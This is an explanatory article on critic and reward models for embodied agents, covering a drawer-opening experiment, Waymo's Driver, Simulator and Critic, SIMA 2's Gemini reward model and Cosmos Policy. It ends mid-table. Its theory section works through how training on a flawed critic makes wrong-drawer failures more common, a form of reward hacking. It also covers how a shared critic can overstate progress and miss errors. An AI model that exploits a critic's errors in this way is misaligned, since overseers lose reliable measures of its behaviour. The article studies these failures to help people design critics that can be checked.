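# Critic models for embodied agents: scoring behaviour, training on the scores, and keeping agent, simulator and critic apart

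## The agent, the simulator and the critic

An embodied agent is an AI model that acts through a real or simulated body, such as a robot arm, a driverless car or a character in a 3D world. Its developers often also use a simulator and a critic. The simulator computes what happens after each action, which lets the agent practise without breaking anything. The critic is a model outside the agent that scores its behaviour, usually from video, and developers use the scores for training, measurement or both. Roboticists more often write "reward model" than "critic". *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 reward models, all of which draw on foundation models, the large networks that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt.

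Reinforcement learning connects the three. The agent acts, a number called the reward comes back, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that behaviour followed by high reward becomes more frequent. Nobody supplies the correct action. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, contrasts this with supervised learning, where the error signal also gives the direction of the correction. A reward only grades, so the learner has to try alternatives and compare their grades. The agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes is its policy, written π, and reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

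$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, makes later rewards count for less. The formula has no separate term for what the developer wanted, so anything that matters about the task has to enter through $r_t$. If a critic supplies $r_t$, its mistakes become part of the reward.

### One drawer, three roles

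In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a person instructs a robot arm to open the middle drawer of three, first in simulation and later on a physical robot.

The agent in their set-up is a diffusion policy, a network that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a short sequence of arm movements. It takes in two camera views and the robot's joint readings, and produces a new sequence 75 times per episode (one attempt from start to finish).

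The simulator is MuJoCo, a physics program. After every action, it computes where the arm and the drawers are and which objects are touching. Because people wrote the program, it stores how far each drawer is open as a number that anyone can read. A learned simulator, or world model, is instead a neural network that predicts the next images or states. If it outputs only images, it may render a convincing open drawer without having a variable that records how far the drawer is open.

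The critic is Robometer, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. It receives the instruction and eight frames from another camera, spaced evenly over the episode, and returns a probability that the robot succeeded. That probability becomes the reward for the last of the 75 decisions, and the first 74 receive no reward. The algorithm then adjusts the policy, and the cycle repeats. One training run takes 40 rounds of 126 episodes, 5,040 in all. Robometer stays frozen throughout, so training changes only the agent.

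### Why the drawer needs a critic

Luo and colleagues read the drawer positions directly from MuJoCo and count an episode as a success if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. If the task fails and the upper drawer, which starts partly open, comes out more than 20 mm further, they record a wrong-object failure, meaning that the agent performed the right action on the wrong object. A reward computed from such positions is a ground-truth reward.

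A real cabinet has no variable that records whether a drawer is open. An engineer could fit a sensor to each drawer, but the next instruction may concern a cup or a towel, and the engineer would have to start again. Liang and colleagues say that the effort of conventional reward design grows with every task a general-purpose robot takes on. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) say in *RoboReward* that real-world robot training has so far depended on either hand-labelled episodes or brittle reward functions tuned by trial and error. Labelling a few hundred episodes by hand is feasible, but Luo and colleagues say that the purpose of a learned reward is to avoid labelling all 5,040 in every training run.

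The critic judges from pictures instead of taking a measurement, and the pictures may not contain the answer. The arm may block the drawer, or the camera angle may hide the difference between 40 mm and 54 mm. Liang and colleagues examined videos of real robots from up to three cameras and found that over a third of the single views gave only partial or insufficient evidence about the task. None of the 27 critics they tested had any way to report that it could not judge, so a score based on a missing view looks like any other score. When given pairs of images that showed nothing of the task, most critics still reported progress.

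### The forms a score can take

Suppose an episode ends with the middle drawer 27 mm open, half the distance required for success. An ideal critic would return quite different values depending on the form of its score.

| Form of score | Result for this episode | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Binary success | 0 | Whether the drawer reached 54 mm |
| Progress in five steps | 3 out of 5 | The opening, given a written definition of each step |
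| Continuous progress | 0.5 | The opening divided by 54 mm, if the scale means that |
| Preference between two episodes | Better than an episode that ended at 10 mm | Which opening is larger |
| Programmed rule | 0 or 0.5, depending on the rule | The stored drawer position and the code |

A critic that returns only success or failure is a success detector. *RoboJev* (2026), for example, adapts a vision-language model using one success-or-failure label per episode. According to *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), vision-language models were first used in robot training mainly as success detectors, and progress scores came later. The drawback of a success detector is that an agent that has yet to succeed learns nothing from getting closer. In the drawer case, a drawer pulled 27 mm open scores 0, the same as one never touched.

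Progress scores fill that gap, and Lee and colleagues tested how much this helps. They took three manipulation tasks from a simulated suite, labelled episodes from the simulator's own data in each of three forms (binary, continuous, five steps), fine-tuned a vision-language model to predict each kind of label from video, and trained policies on the resulting critics. Policies learned the tasks nearly as fast with either progress critic as with the ground-truth reward, but the binary critic did clearly worse. Five steps worked about as well as a continuous scale, and people annotate steps more consistently, so they chose steps for their dataset. Because the ground-truth reward was also binary, the weakness was in the learned binary critic; yes-or-no feedback itself was enough for these policies, which had already learned from demonstrations.

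Critics that give continuous scores measure progress in different ways. When a gripper slips off a handle and backs away to try again, for example, a critic that measures resemblance to a goal image can score the retreat as a setback, as Liang and colleagues point out. A critic that learned progress from elapsed time in successful demonstrations can score the retreat as progress whether or not it helps. A critic that first writes out the remaining steps can also score it as progress if "regrasp" is among them. *D&A* (2026) reports that existing methods for prompting general-purpose models often find progress in failed episodes, partly because they assume that the robot will succeed, and that simple prompts reduce the task to yes-or-no detection.

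Two scores can also share a range but mean different things. Robometer has separate outputs for progress, success and preference. A progress score of 0.5 means the task is half done, while a success score of 0.5 means there is a 50% chance that the task is finished. Luo and colleagues trained on the success output.

Preferences drop the scale altogether. The critic compares two episodes, A and B, and states which did better. To get a reward for a single episode, developers commonly fit a utility $u$ with the Bradley–Terry model:

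$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(A)-u(B))}}$$

The probabilities depend only on differences between utilities, so adding 10 to every utility does not change the probabilities. The utility scale therefore has no fixed zero and no value at which the drawer counts as open. The 27 mm episode ranks above the 10 mm one, although both are failures.

Programmed rules differ from the other four in where the number comes from, since a rule can produce any of these forms. Luo and colleagues use the 54 mm threshold as a success rule, and they also define completion for a drawer that is $d$ millimetres open as

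$$\Phi(d) = \min\big(\max(d/54,\,0),\,1\big)$$

One of their rewards is the change in Φ at each decision. Before discounting, these rewards sum to final completion minus initial completion, so an agent gains nothing by pulling the drawer out and pushing it back in.

### What "verifiable" means

Developers often call their feedback verifiable. For instance, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that its model's structured record of objects and road layout provides "strong verifiable feedback signals". In the useful sense of the word, a score is verifiable if someone can establish whether it is right without relying on the critic's judgement.

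Programmed rules come closest, because anyone with the stored drawer positions can run the code again and get the same number. This verifies that the developer applied the rule, but not that the rule captures the task. Under the 54 mm rule, a robot that opens the middle drawer succeeds even if it also drags out the upper one. Luo and colleagues therefore separately counted every episode in which the upper drawer moved more than 20 mm, whether or not the episode was scored a success.

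How easily a learned critic's score can be checked depends on the form of the score. A person with a ruler can confirm or overturn a success verdict, and can check a step score the same way once someone has written down what step 3 requires. A preference between two episodes can be checked if a measurement ranks them, as millimetres do here. Checking "opened it more gently" would require a force sensor or, failing that, another judgement.

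Consistent scores can still be wrong. Luo and colleagues scored 32 stored episodes again on a second software installation and got exactly the same Robometer scores, which shows that the critic is reproducible but not whether the drawer was open. A learned judgement is verifiable only as far as somebody has compared it with outcomes, and only for the kinds of episode in that comparison. If the sample contains few wrong-drawer episodes, a critic can pass while scoring those highly, and training may then make them common.

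### The critic and the value function

The word "critic" has a second meaning in reinforcement learning, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Punish/Reward*, Widrow, Gupta and Maitra (1973) called their method "learning with a critic". Their system played blackjack with no knowledge of the game or its object, and the critic was only the result of each game. The algorithm reinforced the system's decisions after a win and adjusted the system against them after a loss. The system's play came close to the best known strategy.

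Ten years later, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) had a program balance a pole on a moving cart. This was a harder learning problem than blackjack because the only outside signal was failure, which arrived long after the push that caused it. The program had two learning elements. One chose which way to push. The other, the "adaptive critic element", learned to predict failure and so turned a rare signal into feedback at every moment. Barto, Sutton and Watkins later showed how a similar algorithm fits the general theory of sequential decisions.

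That second element is what textbooks now call a value function, the agent's running estimate of future reward, and algorithms that use one still go by the name "actor-critic". It works by comparing successive predictions. If $V(s_t)$ is the estimate in situation $s_t$, the learning signal is

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

which is positive when things have turned out better than the last estimate. When the gripper closes on the middle handle, the reward is still zero, but $V$ rises because similar moments have led to high final scores, and the agent gets credit for the grip straight away.

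Barto separated the two meanings by dividing the critic into a fixed part, which assigns the primary reward, and an adaptive part, which predicts future primary reward. In the drawer experiment, Robometer is the fixed part. The adaptive part is a separate value network that uses the same encoded observations as the policy and learns during training. Its estimates depend on who is acting, so a hand on the handle has a higher value if the agent is skilled. The score of a finished episode should not depend on who acted.

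The value network also doesn't correct the critic's errors, because it is trained to predict the critic's scores. If Robometer wrongly gives high scores for opening the upper drawer, the value network learns to predict a high score for a grip on the upper handle.

### Four ways to be separate

Developers who describe an agent, a simulator and a critic may mean several different things by keeping them apart.

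The weakest claim is that the agent, simulator and critic have different functions. The agent produces actions, the simulator produces next states, and the critic produces scores. A single network can fill two of these roles if someone asks it first for the next movement and then whether the drawer is open. SAFE, a failure detector that Liang and colleagues review, is a small add-on to the agent's own network and computes its score from the agent's internal features. The score has its own purpose and can give early warning. But if those features confuse the upper drawer with the middle one, both the action and the score are based on that mistake.

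A stronger condition is that the critic has its own weights, which training the agent does not alter. Models with separate weights can still come from the same pretrained model, as at Waymo, which adapts its driver, simulator and critic from one foundation model. Liang and colleagues note that a critic inherits biases from pretraining along with its representations, and that a student model, a small one trained to copy a larger teacher, also learns the teacher's errors.

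Giving the critic different information from the agent is another way to separate them, and in some ways a more useful one. Robometer receives video from a camera other than the agent's two, and its frames cover the whole episode, whereas the agent had to act before the outcome was known. More views can help considerably. Liang and colleagues tested five critics that accept several camera feeds separately, and all five did better with a poor main view plus two others than with a good view alone. The simulator's stored positions provide still more information, because neither the agent nor Robometer receives them. Even a model that scores its own behaviour could catch some of its errors if it received readings from a drawer sensor.

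It also matters who built the critic, who can change it, and who gains from a good score. Luo and colleagues trained their agent on critics that other research groups had published. A company that owns the agent, simulator and critic can revise the critic when its scores are inconvenient, and outsiders may never find out. Separate ownership helps with this problem but does little by itself to make the critic more accurate, since two organisations can fine-tune the same public model on the same public videos.

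Separating functions takes only a different prompt or a small added output, so a system may separate nothing else. Separate weights require more memory and training, separate information requires more sensors, and separate ownership requires giving an outsider access. Sharing also makes engineering sense, because knowledge of how drawers move helps with opening them, simulating them and judging whether they are open.

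Even all four kinds of separation do not guarantee that a critic can be trusted. In the drawer experiment, Robometer differed from the agent in its job, weights, camera and makers, but it still scored an episode that opened the upper drawer as highly as one that opened the middle drawer.

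## How Waymo and Google DeepMind combine the three roles

In the drawer experiment, the critic and the agent came from different research groups. Waymo runs driverless taxis, and Google DeepMind trained an agent called SIMA 2 to play video games. Each company built its own agent and critic from a single family of models. Both use the critic first to train the agent and then to measure how good it has become.

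### One foundation model at Waymo

Waymo starts from a large network called the Waymo Foundation Model. One part fuses camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data for fast reactions. Another part, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, handles scenes that require knowledge of the world. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead, where the lane may be physically clear but the car should turn around or take another route. A decoder uses the output of both parts to predict what other road users will do, map the road and propose a path for the car.

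Waymo was already using this model for both driving and simulation (Waymo, 2024). By December 2025 it was adapting the model into three kinds of large teacher model, the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic. The Driver has to run in real time on a car's computer, and the other two have to process hundreds of millions of miles of driving. The teachers are too big for this, so Waymo distils each one into a smaller student.

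The Critic teacher's outputs train the student models and also go into the evaluation datasets that Waymo builds automatically. A mistake by the teacher can therefore end up both in the student and in the data that might have exposed the student's mistake, unless people or some other source correct the labels.

Inside the foundation model, the parts exchange embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that carry a lot of information but are unreadable to a person. The model also produces a structured record of objects and road layout, which Waymo describes as a source of verifiable feedback. If the record holds the positions of the car and a cyclist, a short program can compute the distance between them, much as Luo and colleagues computed how far a drawer was open.

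How much such a program verifies depends on where the record came from. In Waymo's example of a simulated scene, the Simulator generates the camera and lidar data from the structured record, so the cyclist's position in the record is exact. On a real street, a neural network has to infer the record from sensor data. If the network misses the cyclist, the program will still compute the gaps to everything else correctly and report no problem.

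Rules also cover only part of what the Critic assesses. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic assesses safety, compliance with traffic law and how comfortable the braking feels. An engineer can calculate deceleration from a log, but it takes judgement to decide whether a passenger would mind it.

### Waymo's two learning loops

In the inner loop, the Driver learns by reinforcement learning, using the Simulator and the Critic. Waymo stresses that the simulation must be closed-loop, meaning that surrounding traffic responds to the Driver. In a replayed recording, a car that cut across three lanes would follow its recorded path however hard the Driver braked, so the score would be for an encounter that could not happen in real traffic.

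The outer loop starts on real roads. Suppose a car drives past a school bus that has stopped to let children off. The loop should then run as follows:

1. The Critic flags the event in the driving log.
2. Waymo generates a better alternative, such as stopping behind the bus, and uses it to train the Driver.
3. The Simulator tests the improved behaviour, and the Critic checks that the problem has gone.
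4. Waymo's safety framework, its process for approving releases, has to find no unreasonable risk before the new Driver goes on the road.

The Simulator can also rerun an event with different driving. Waymo (2026) describes using it to check whether the Driver could safely have driven more confidently when it yielded. This helps with excessive caution, which leaves no crash or near miss in the log.

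The Critic both flags the events that enter the outer loop and tests the Driver at the end of it, and this is the design's main weakness. If the Critic doesn't flag passing the bus, the event never enters the loop. If it flags the event but gives a passing score to a car that merely slows down, a Driver that has learned to slow down passes the test. Neither mistake would be visible in the Critic's own scores.

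In August 2026, Waymo described two safeguards that its December account had left out. The first is feedback from riders and communities, which also helps to find problems, so a parent's complaint could start the loop even if the Critic had missed the bus. The second is that Waymo uses several evaluation methods and expert human judgement when deciding whether to deploy. However, people can look at only a small part of the driving. The Critic examines millions of road miles a week, along with tens of billions in simulation, and Waymo says this automation frees its engineers for the most complex cases.

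Waymo also says that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". According to the December account, however, the Critic and the Driver started as the same model, and Waymo neither repeated nor withdrew that description in August.

### The validation layer in the car

Waymo also runs a separate validation layer in the car, which checks every path the Driver proposes and can block one that risks a collision or breaks a limit. Because this layer acts before the car moves, while the Critic scores behaviour afterwards, it can contain some of the Critic's mistakes. For example, if the Critic had rewarded following other cars too closely, the layer could still reject a path that left too little room to stop.

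In its August post, Waymo calls this layer "AI-based" and says that it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning to check paths against hard physical constraints and traffic laws. Gravell had mistakenly presumed in *Waymo AI*, a write-up of the December account, that the layer was not a learned model. Even to apply hard constraints, the layer has to know where the other cars are. In the December account, the foundation model's decoder produces both paths and signals for validating them. If the onboard system works the same way, the layer gets part of its information from the model it is checking.

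Some researchers make the critic part of the agent. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) describes a driving model whose critic finds errors in a rough first path and corrects its speed and direction before the car moves. The paper reports a success rate of 73.33% on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop driving benchmark. Because the critic helps choose the action, the result has to be evaluated separately, here by the benchmark.

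### What Waymo's accounts can show

A developer's own account is good evidence of how its system fits together. Without one, outsiders could not know that the Critic and the Driver share a foundation model. They can work out little for themselves, as Gravell's wrong guess about the validation layer shows.

It is much weaker evidence that the Critic is accurate. Waymo doesn't report how often the Critic misses problems or raises false alarms, or how often its engineers disagree with the Critic. It also doesn't compare a Driver trained with the Critic to one trained without it. Waymo does report more than a ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. But that result reflects the whole operation, including the sensors, maps and validation layer, and training with a mediocre Critic could still have produced a good Driver.

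Waymo also has a commercial reason to present its design as the safe one. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that the company published the August post to counter the idea that better AI is a shortcut to safe driverless cars. Competitors such as Tesla and Wayve are pursuing more unified systems, which take in sensor data and output steering commands. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo because of its long head start, and concludes that Waymo's experience gives its argument weight but doesn't settle the debate.

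### How SIMA 2 learns from a Gemini critic

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) gives more experimental detail. The agent is a fine-tuned version of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. It sees the game screen but has no access to the game's internal variables, and it responds with key presses and mouse movements. Most of its training data came from people playing games.

The SIMA Team then used reinforcement learning on tasks that each had a starting point in a game, an instruction and a programmed function that checked the result. To let the agent learn without such functions, the team added two more Gemini models: a task setter, which proposes instructions that the agent can probably carry out from where it is, and a reward model, which is the critic.

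The reward model receives a video of each episode and scores it from 0 to 100 using a written rubric. The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it took unnecessary actions, and a score of 50 or more counts as success. The agent trains on the scored episodes, produces new ones and trains again.

The team developed the rubric by comparing the scores with human preferences between pairs of episodes in a small dataset and adjusting the prompt to make the two match more closely. This comparison can show that the better of two attempts tends to get the higher score, but not that 50 is the right threshold. A critic that gave every near miss 60 and every success 90 would match the human preferences and still count every near miss as a success. The team had also collected yes-or-no success ratings from people, which could be used to test the threshold, but it does not report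 how often the reward model matched them.

Human ratings would also have been an imperfect standard. Elsewhere in its evaluations, the SIMA Team collected five independent ratings for each video because raters sometimes disagreed about whether the agent had succeeded.

### The results in ASKA and Genie 3

The first test took place in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. The team chose a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening a menu. At first, SIMA 2 scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

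In a second ASKA experiment, the task setter chose which skills the agent practised, concentrating on those needed to progress in the game. It also received the reward model's evaluations so that it could give the agent more practice at its weaker skills. One of these was using the crafting menu, which SIMA 2 struggled with at first but eventually learned to do.

This gives the critic a third function, because its scores now help decide which tasks the agent attempts. If the reward model scores crafting too high, the agent gets a reward for crafting badly and may also practise it less. Scores that are too low could keep the agent practising a skill it already has.

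The team then moved to Genie 3, a learned simulator that generates a 3D world from text or an image and lets the agent move around in it. They trained SIMA 2 on tasks in urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and tested it on tasks in natural scenes, such as reaching a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and the trained agent also beat the original on most of the test tasks.

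The agent, task setter, simulator and critic in this last experiment were all learned models from one company. The SIMA Team presents it as a preliminary example of an agent learning inside a universal world model. It shows that the loop can run without a game studio building the world or a programmer writing the rewards, which is an advance because it gives agents more places to practise.

### When the critic also measures progress

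The score curves in ASKA and Genie 3 come from the same reward model that supplied the training signal. To see why this matters, write the average critic score as $C = T + e$, where $T$ is the score that an accurate judge would give and $e$ is the critic's average error. The rise in the curve is then

$$\Delta C = \Delta T + \Delta e$$

If the critic scores behaviour ten points too high both before and after training, the error cancels and the curve shows the true improvement. But if training makes behaviour that the critic overrates more common, $e$ grows, and that growth looks the same on the curve as real progress.

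The natural test scenes in Genie 3 show that SIMA 2 had learned more than the layout of particular streets, but they don't remove the problem, because the same critic scores the agent in both natural and city scenes. Suppose the reward model gives a high score whenever the target object fills the screen, even if the instruction was to do something with it. An agent that had learned to walk up to objects and stop would then score well in a forest as well as in a city.

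The comparison with people has a similar weakness. The agent had trained on the rubric's scores, so it had learned to avoid actions that the rubric counts as unnecessary. The human players had no such training and could lose points for looking around on the way to the berries.

In a better test, people directed the agent through ASKA's technology tree, the series of things a player has to gather and build to progress. The version from the second ASKA experiment got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. This is good evidence that SIMA 2 had learned something useful, because ASKA's own rules determine whether a player has the materials for a shelter, and a reward model that scores too generously cannot change them.

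This test doesn't show how much of the rise in scores was real. An agent could reach the shelter even if the reward model had been wrong about a fair number of other skills. The agent tested had also practised with the task setter, so the result does not directly confirm the scores on the fixed tasks, and there is no equivalent test for Genie 3. The SIMA Team doesn't say how many times it ran each agent, or whether the people giving instructions knew which agent they were directing.

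The team could have checked more of the ASKA results largely with tools it already had. It had compared SIMA 2 with its predecessor in the game using programmed tests, which read on-screen text and examine pixel colours or the agent's actions. Running these tests before and after self-improvement would have given a second curve, scored by a different method. The tests cannot cover every task, but they could check some, such as opening a menu, which usually puts recognisable text on the screen.

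### How separate the critics are

The four kinds of separation come out similarly for the two systems, although the details differ.

| | Waymo's Critic | SIMA 2's reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Scores driving and flags problems | Scores videos of episodes |
| Weights | Its own, adapted from the Driver's foundation model | A separate Gemini-based model; the agent is a fine-tuned Gemini |
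| Information | Logs that include what happened after each decision | The instruction and the whole video, but no game state |
| Ownership | Waymo owns all three roles | Google DeepMind owns the agent and critic; another company makes ASKA |

Like Robometer, both critics have the advantage of hindsight. After a car pulls out, Waymo's Critic can detect from the log that an approaching driver had to brake. SIMA 2 has only a short memory, but its reward model receives the whole episode.

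Hindsight does not help with something missing from both models' inputs, such as a campfire behind a wall. Waymo does not say whether its Critic receives any sensor data that the Driver lacks. A report from a rider or a parent can supply what both models missed, so the August additions do more to separate the Critic from the Driver than another model with the same inputs would.

The technology-tree test is also more convincing because another company wrote the rules of ASKA, whereas Google DeepMind could change its reward model's prompt at any time. In Genie 3, Google DeepMind made the world, the agent and the critic.

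### A single network for actions, futures and values

*Cosmos Policy* (2026), from researchers at NVIDIA and Stanford University, goes further and puts several roles into one network. It adapts a video-generating model to control robots. Because a video model predicts a sequence of frames, the researchers inserted extra frames that hold numbers instead of pictures. The sequence contains, in order, the current state, an action, the predicted next state and that state's value. The same network can fill in any of the last three.

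In this design, the value comes from a value function rather than a critic. The network learns this function from recorded outcomes, given either as success or failure or as the fraction of the task completed. These outcomes, rather than the network's own estimates, define success during training. When the robot is working, however, the network's estimates can determine the robot's next action.

The robot can use the network in two ways. It can simply carry out the action that the network proposes, or it can plan, in which case the network:

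- proposes several actions;
- predicts the next state three times for each action;
- estimates the value of each predicted state five times.

That makes 15 value estimates per action. The planner checks whether most of them predict success or failure, averages the estimates in the majority and chooses the action with the best average. Repeated estimates reduce random variation, but if the network has learned something wrong about the task, all 15 can be wrong.

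Other designs merge the simulator and the critic. *A Survey* (2025) describes Vista, a driving model that simulates the outcome of a manoeuvre and then assesses its quality or safety. This design needs no hand-written reward, but its score won't reflect a danger that the simulation leaves out.

### The case for a shared backbone

A critic may need the same knowledge as the agent. In Waymo's example of a burning vehicle, a critic that did not understand fire might score the Driver lower for taking a longer route when the lane was clear. A critic given a weaker foundation to make it more independent could disagree with the Driver more often because it is wrong more often.

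In *Cosmos Policy*, starting from a pretrained video model helped more than training the policy to predict outcomes along with actions. Average success fell by 3.9 percentage points when the researchers trained the whole network from scratch, and by 1.5 points when they removed additional training targets such as future states and values. On a real robot folding shirts, the version trained from scratch scored 18.7 points lower than the full one, and its movements were so jerky that the researchers stopped testing it for fear of damage.

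Models with the same origin can also differ greatly in ability. Before any training on game actions, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the SIMA Team's programmed tests, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. Yet judging by the technology-tree result, a Gemini model could score videos well enough to help SIMA 2 improve. Recognising that a campfire is out is easier than finding it and working out which keys to press, so a critic can be useful even when its base model could not do the task.

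### The case against it

The same *Cosmos Policy* experiments also show a failure. In one task, the robot had to open a plastic bag with a slider, and a few millimetres could decide whether it kept its grip. The first version of the network had learned this task only from successful demonstrations. In one example from the paper, it predicted that the robot would keep hold of the slider, but the grip failed. The prediction agreed with the planned action, but that agreement was no evidence that the plan would work.

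To address this, the researchers trained a copy of the network on 648 recorded episodes, including failures. Most came from earlier tests of all the robot policies in the study, so they included attempts by other models. The retrained copy predicted slips more accurately, and planning with it raised the average score on the two hardest tasks by 12.5 points over acting without planning. But choosing one short sequence of actions now took about five seconds.

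For planning, the researchers also kept the original network as the policy and used the retrained copy to predict states and values. They wanted the copy's predictions to fit the behaviour of the policy whose episodes it had learned from, and did not give independence as an aim. But the project, which began with one network for everything, ended up with separate weights for acting and for evaluating actions. Separate weights would not have revealed the slipping grip without records of what had happened on the real robot.

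The experiments don't show whether a critic from a different model family would do better. A developer could test this by scoring the same agent's episodes with two critics of similar ability, one from the agent's model family and one from another, and comparing their scores with measured outcomes. The main measure would be how many of the agent's failures each critic missed. Neither Waymo nor the SIMA Team reports such a comparison, and *Cosmos Policy* tests its shared network against versions with less training, not against separate networks of the same size.

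## Theory: what training does with a critic's errors

Training on a critic's scores changes which episodes occur, so a mistake that affected one episode in seven may soon affect one in four. A short calculation using only episodes recorded before training predicts which mistakes will become more common.

### From scores to a new policy

Treat a policy as a probability distribution over whole episodes. The old policy produces episode $\tau$ with probability $p_0(\tau)$, and the critic gives that episode the score $s(\tau)$. Training looks for a new distribution $p$ with a higher average score. Developers often add a KL penalty, which charges the new policy for moving away from the old one, because the critic may be unreliable on unfamiliar behaviour. The quantity to maximise is then

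$$\sum_\tau p(\tau)\,s(\tau)\;-\;\beta\sum_\tau p(\tau)\ln\frac{p(\tau)}{p_0(\tau)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence. It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as the new policy puts more probability on episodes that were rare under the old one. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised, so training changes the policy less when $\beta$ is larger.

To find the best $p$, write the score as $s = \beta \ln e^{s/\beta}$ and move it inside the logarithm:

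$$-\beta\sum_\tau p(\tau)\ln\frac{p(\tau)}{p_0(\tau)\,e^{s(\tau)/\beta}}$$

The terms $p_0(\tau)\,e^{s(\tau)/\beta}$ do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, $Z$, turns them into a distribution:

$$p^*(\tau)=\frac{p_0(\tau)\,e^{s(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The objective now equals $\beta\ln Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $p$ and $p^*$. The first term does not depend on $p$, and the divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when $p=p^*$, so $p^*$ is the best new policy. This is the old policy with every episode reweighted by exp(score/β). Two episodes with the same score get the same multiplier, even if the robot opened a different drawer in each.

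For a class of episodes, such as all those that open the wrong drawer, the new share is the old share multiplied by the class's average of $e^{s/\beta}$ and divided by the average over all episodes. Under weak training $e^{s/\beta}$ is close to $1+s/\beta$, which gives

$$p^*(c)\approx p_0(c)\left[1+\frac{\bar s_c-\bar s}{\beta}\right]$$

where $\bar s_c$ is the mean score of class $c$ and $\bar s$ is the mean over all episodes. An outcome therefore becomes more frequent exactly when its mean score is above the overall mean. It does not have to score higher than success.

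The reweighting formula predates its use in robotics. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) used it to explain why language models often agree more with users' false beliefs after training on human preferences. Its β is the inverse of the one here. Luo and colleagues applied the same condition to the drawer task.

### The drawer task in numbers

Before training with Robometer, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of episodes and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. Robometer's mean scores were .64 for the successes and .61 for the wrong-object failures. The overall mean was .32, which implies a mean of about .18 for the remaining failures, most of which made little progress with any drawer.

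As an illustration, suppose that every episode gets the mean score of its class, and set 1/β to 2.

| Outcome | Share before | Score | Multiplier $e^{2s}$ | Share × multiplier | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | .64 | 3.60 | .619 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | .61 | 3.39 | .478 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | .18 | 1.43 | .985 | 47% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 2.08. The shares of successes and wrong-object failures both grow, while the share of other failures shrinks. Robometer scores successes higher than wrong-object failures, but the gap of .03 hardly affects the multipliers. The average score rises from .32 to about .42, so a developer who watched only the score and the success rate would see no reason to worry.

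Weak training would make the wrong-object failures rarer only if they scored below about .27, the mean score of all the other episodes. If Robometer had scored them at .18, like other failures, the same calculation would give 34% successes and 11% wrong-object failures. The scoring mistake therefore also reduces successes somewhat.

A heavier KL penalty does not solve the problem. With 1/β at 0.5, successes rise only to 20% and wrong-object failures to 16%, so the robot learns less of both. A much lighter penalty eventually favours success, but wrong-object failures first grow to 37% of episodes. They peak when 1/β is about 9, where the average score reaches their own score of .61, and return to their original 14% only when 1/β is about 54. Even that return depends on the artificial assumption that every success outscores every wrong-object failure.

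Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops an unwanted behaviour from increasing, which is to subtract a penalty from the behaviour's score. Here, with 1/β = 2, the penalty would be about 0.30. Wrong-object failures would stay at 14%, and successes would reach 33%. But someone has to identify the wrong-object failures to penalise them, and Robometer's scores barely distinguish them from successes.

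### Which episodes compete

The overall mean is the right comparison only if the agent can replace a wrong-object failure with any other kind of episode. In a second task, Luo and colleagues had a robot stack a red cube on a block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so if it learned to reach for the other position, it would stack the other cube. The realistic alternative to stacking the decoy was therefore stacking the red cube, not failing to stack anything.

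In general, an outcome becomes more common when its mean score exceeds the mean of the episodes it competes with. These are all episodes in the drawer task and the correct stacks in the cube task. A decoy stack can score far above the overall mean and still disappear if correct stacks score higher. Applying the rule therefore requires knowing which outcomes the agent can exchange for one another, and a mistake about this can reverse the prediction.

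The formula also assumes that training can produce any reweighting of the old episodes and nothing else. But a real policy is a network whose weights affect many situations at once, and reinforcement learning can produce movements that the old policy never made. The formula cannot predict these movements, because an episode with zero probability stays at zero however high its score. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the formula as an approximation when they train the whole policy network, although the directions it predicted matched their experimental results.

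Choosing among several attempts has a similar effect without any training. Shapira and colleagues show that picking the highest-scored of N attempts makes an unwanted behaviour more common if it is overrepresented among the top scores. With the drawer scores in the table, picking the highest-scored of four attempts would yield a success 53% of the time and a wrong-object failure 25% of the time. With twenty attempts, at least one success is very likely, and wrong-object failures drop to about 2%. Only the order of the scores matters, so a gap of .03 has the same effect as a gap of .30. The planner in *Cosmos Policy* also selects this way, picking the proposed action with the highest estimated value.

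### When success starts to fall

So far the critic has scored success slightly higher than opening the wrong drawer, and both have become more common. Strong training can produce a different pattern, because $e^{s/\beta}$ gives more and more weight to the highest scores.

Suppose that nine in ten wrong-object failures score .50 and one in ten scores 1.00, perhaps because the upper drawer ends up in full view of the camera, and that all the other numbers stay the same. The mean score for these failures is now .55, further below the .64 for success than before.

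| 1/β | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure | Mean critic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
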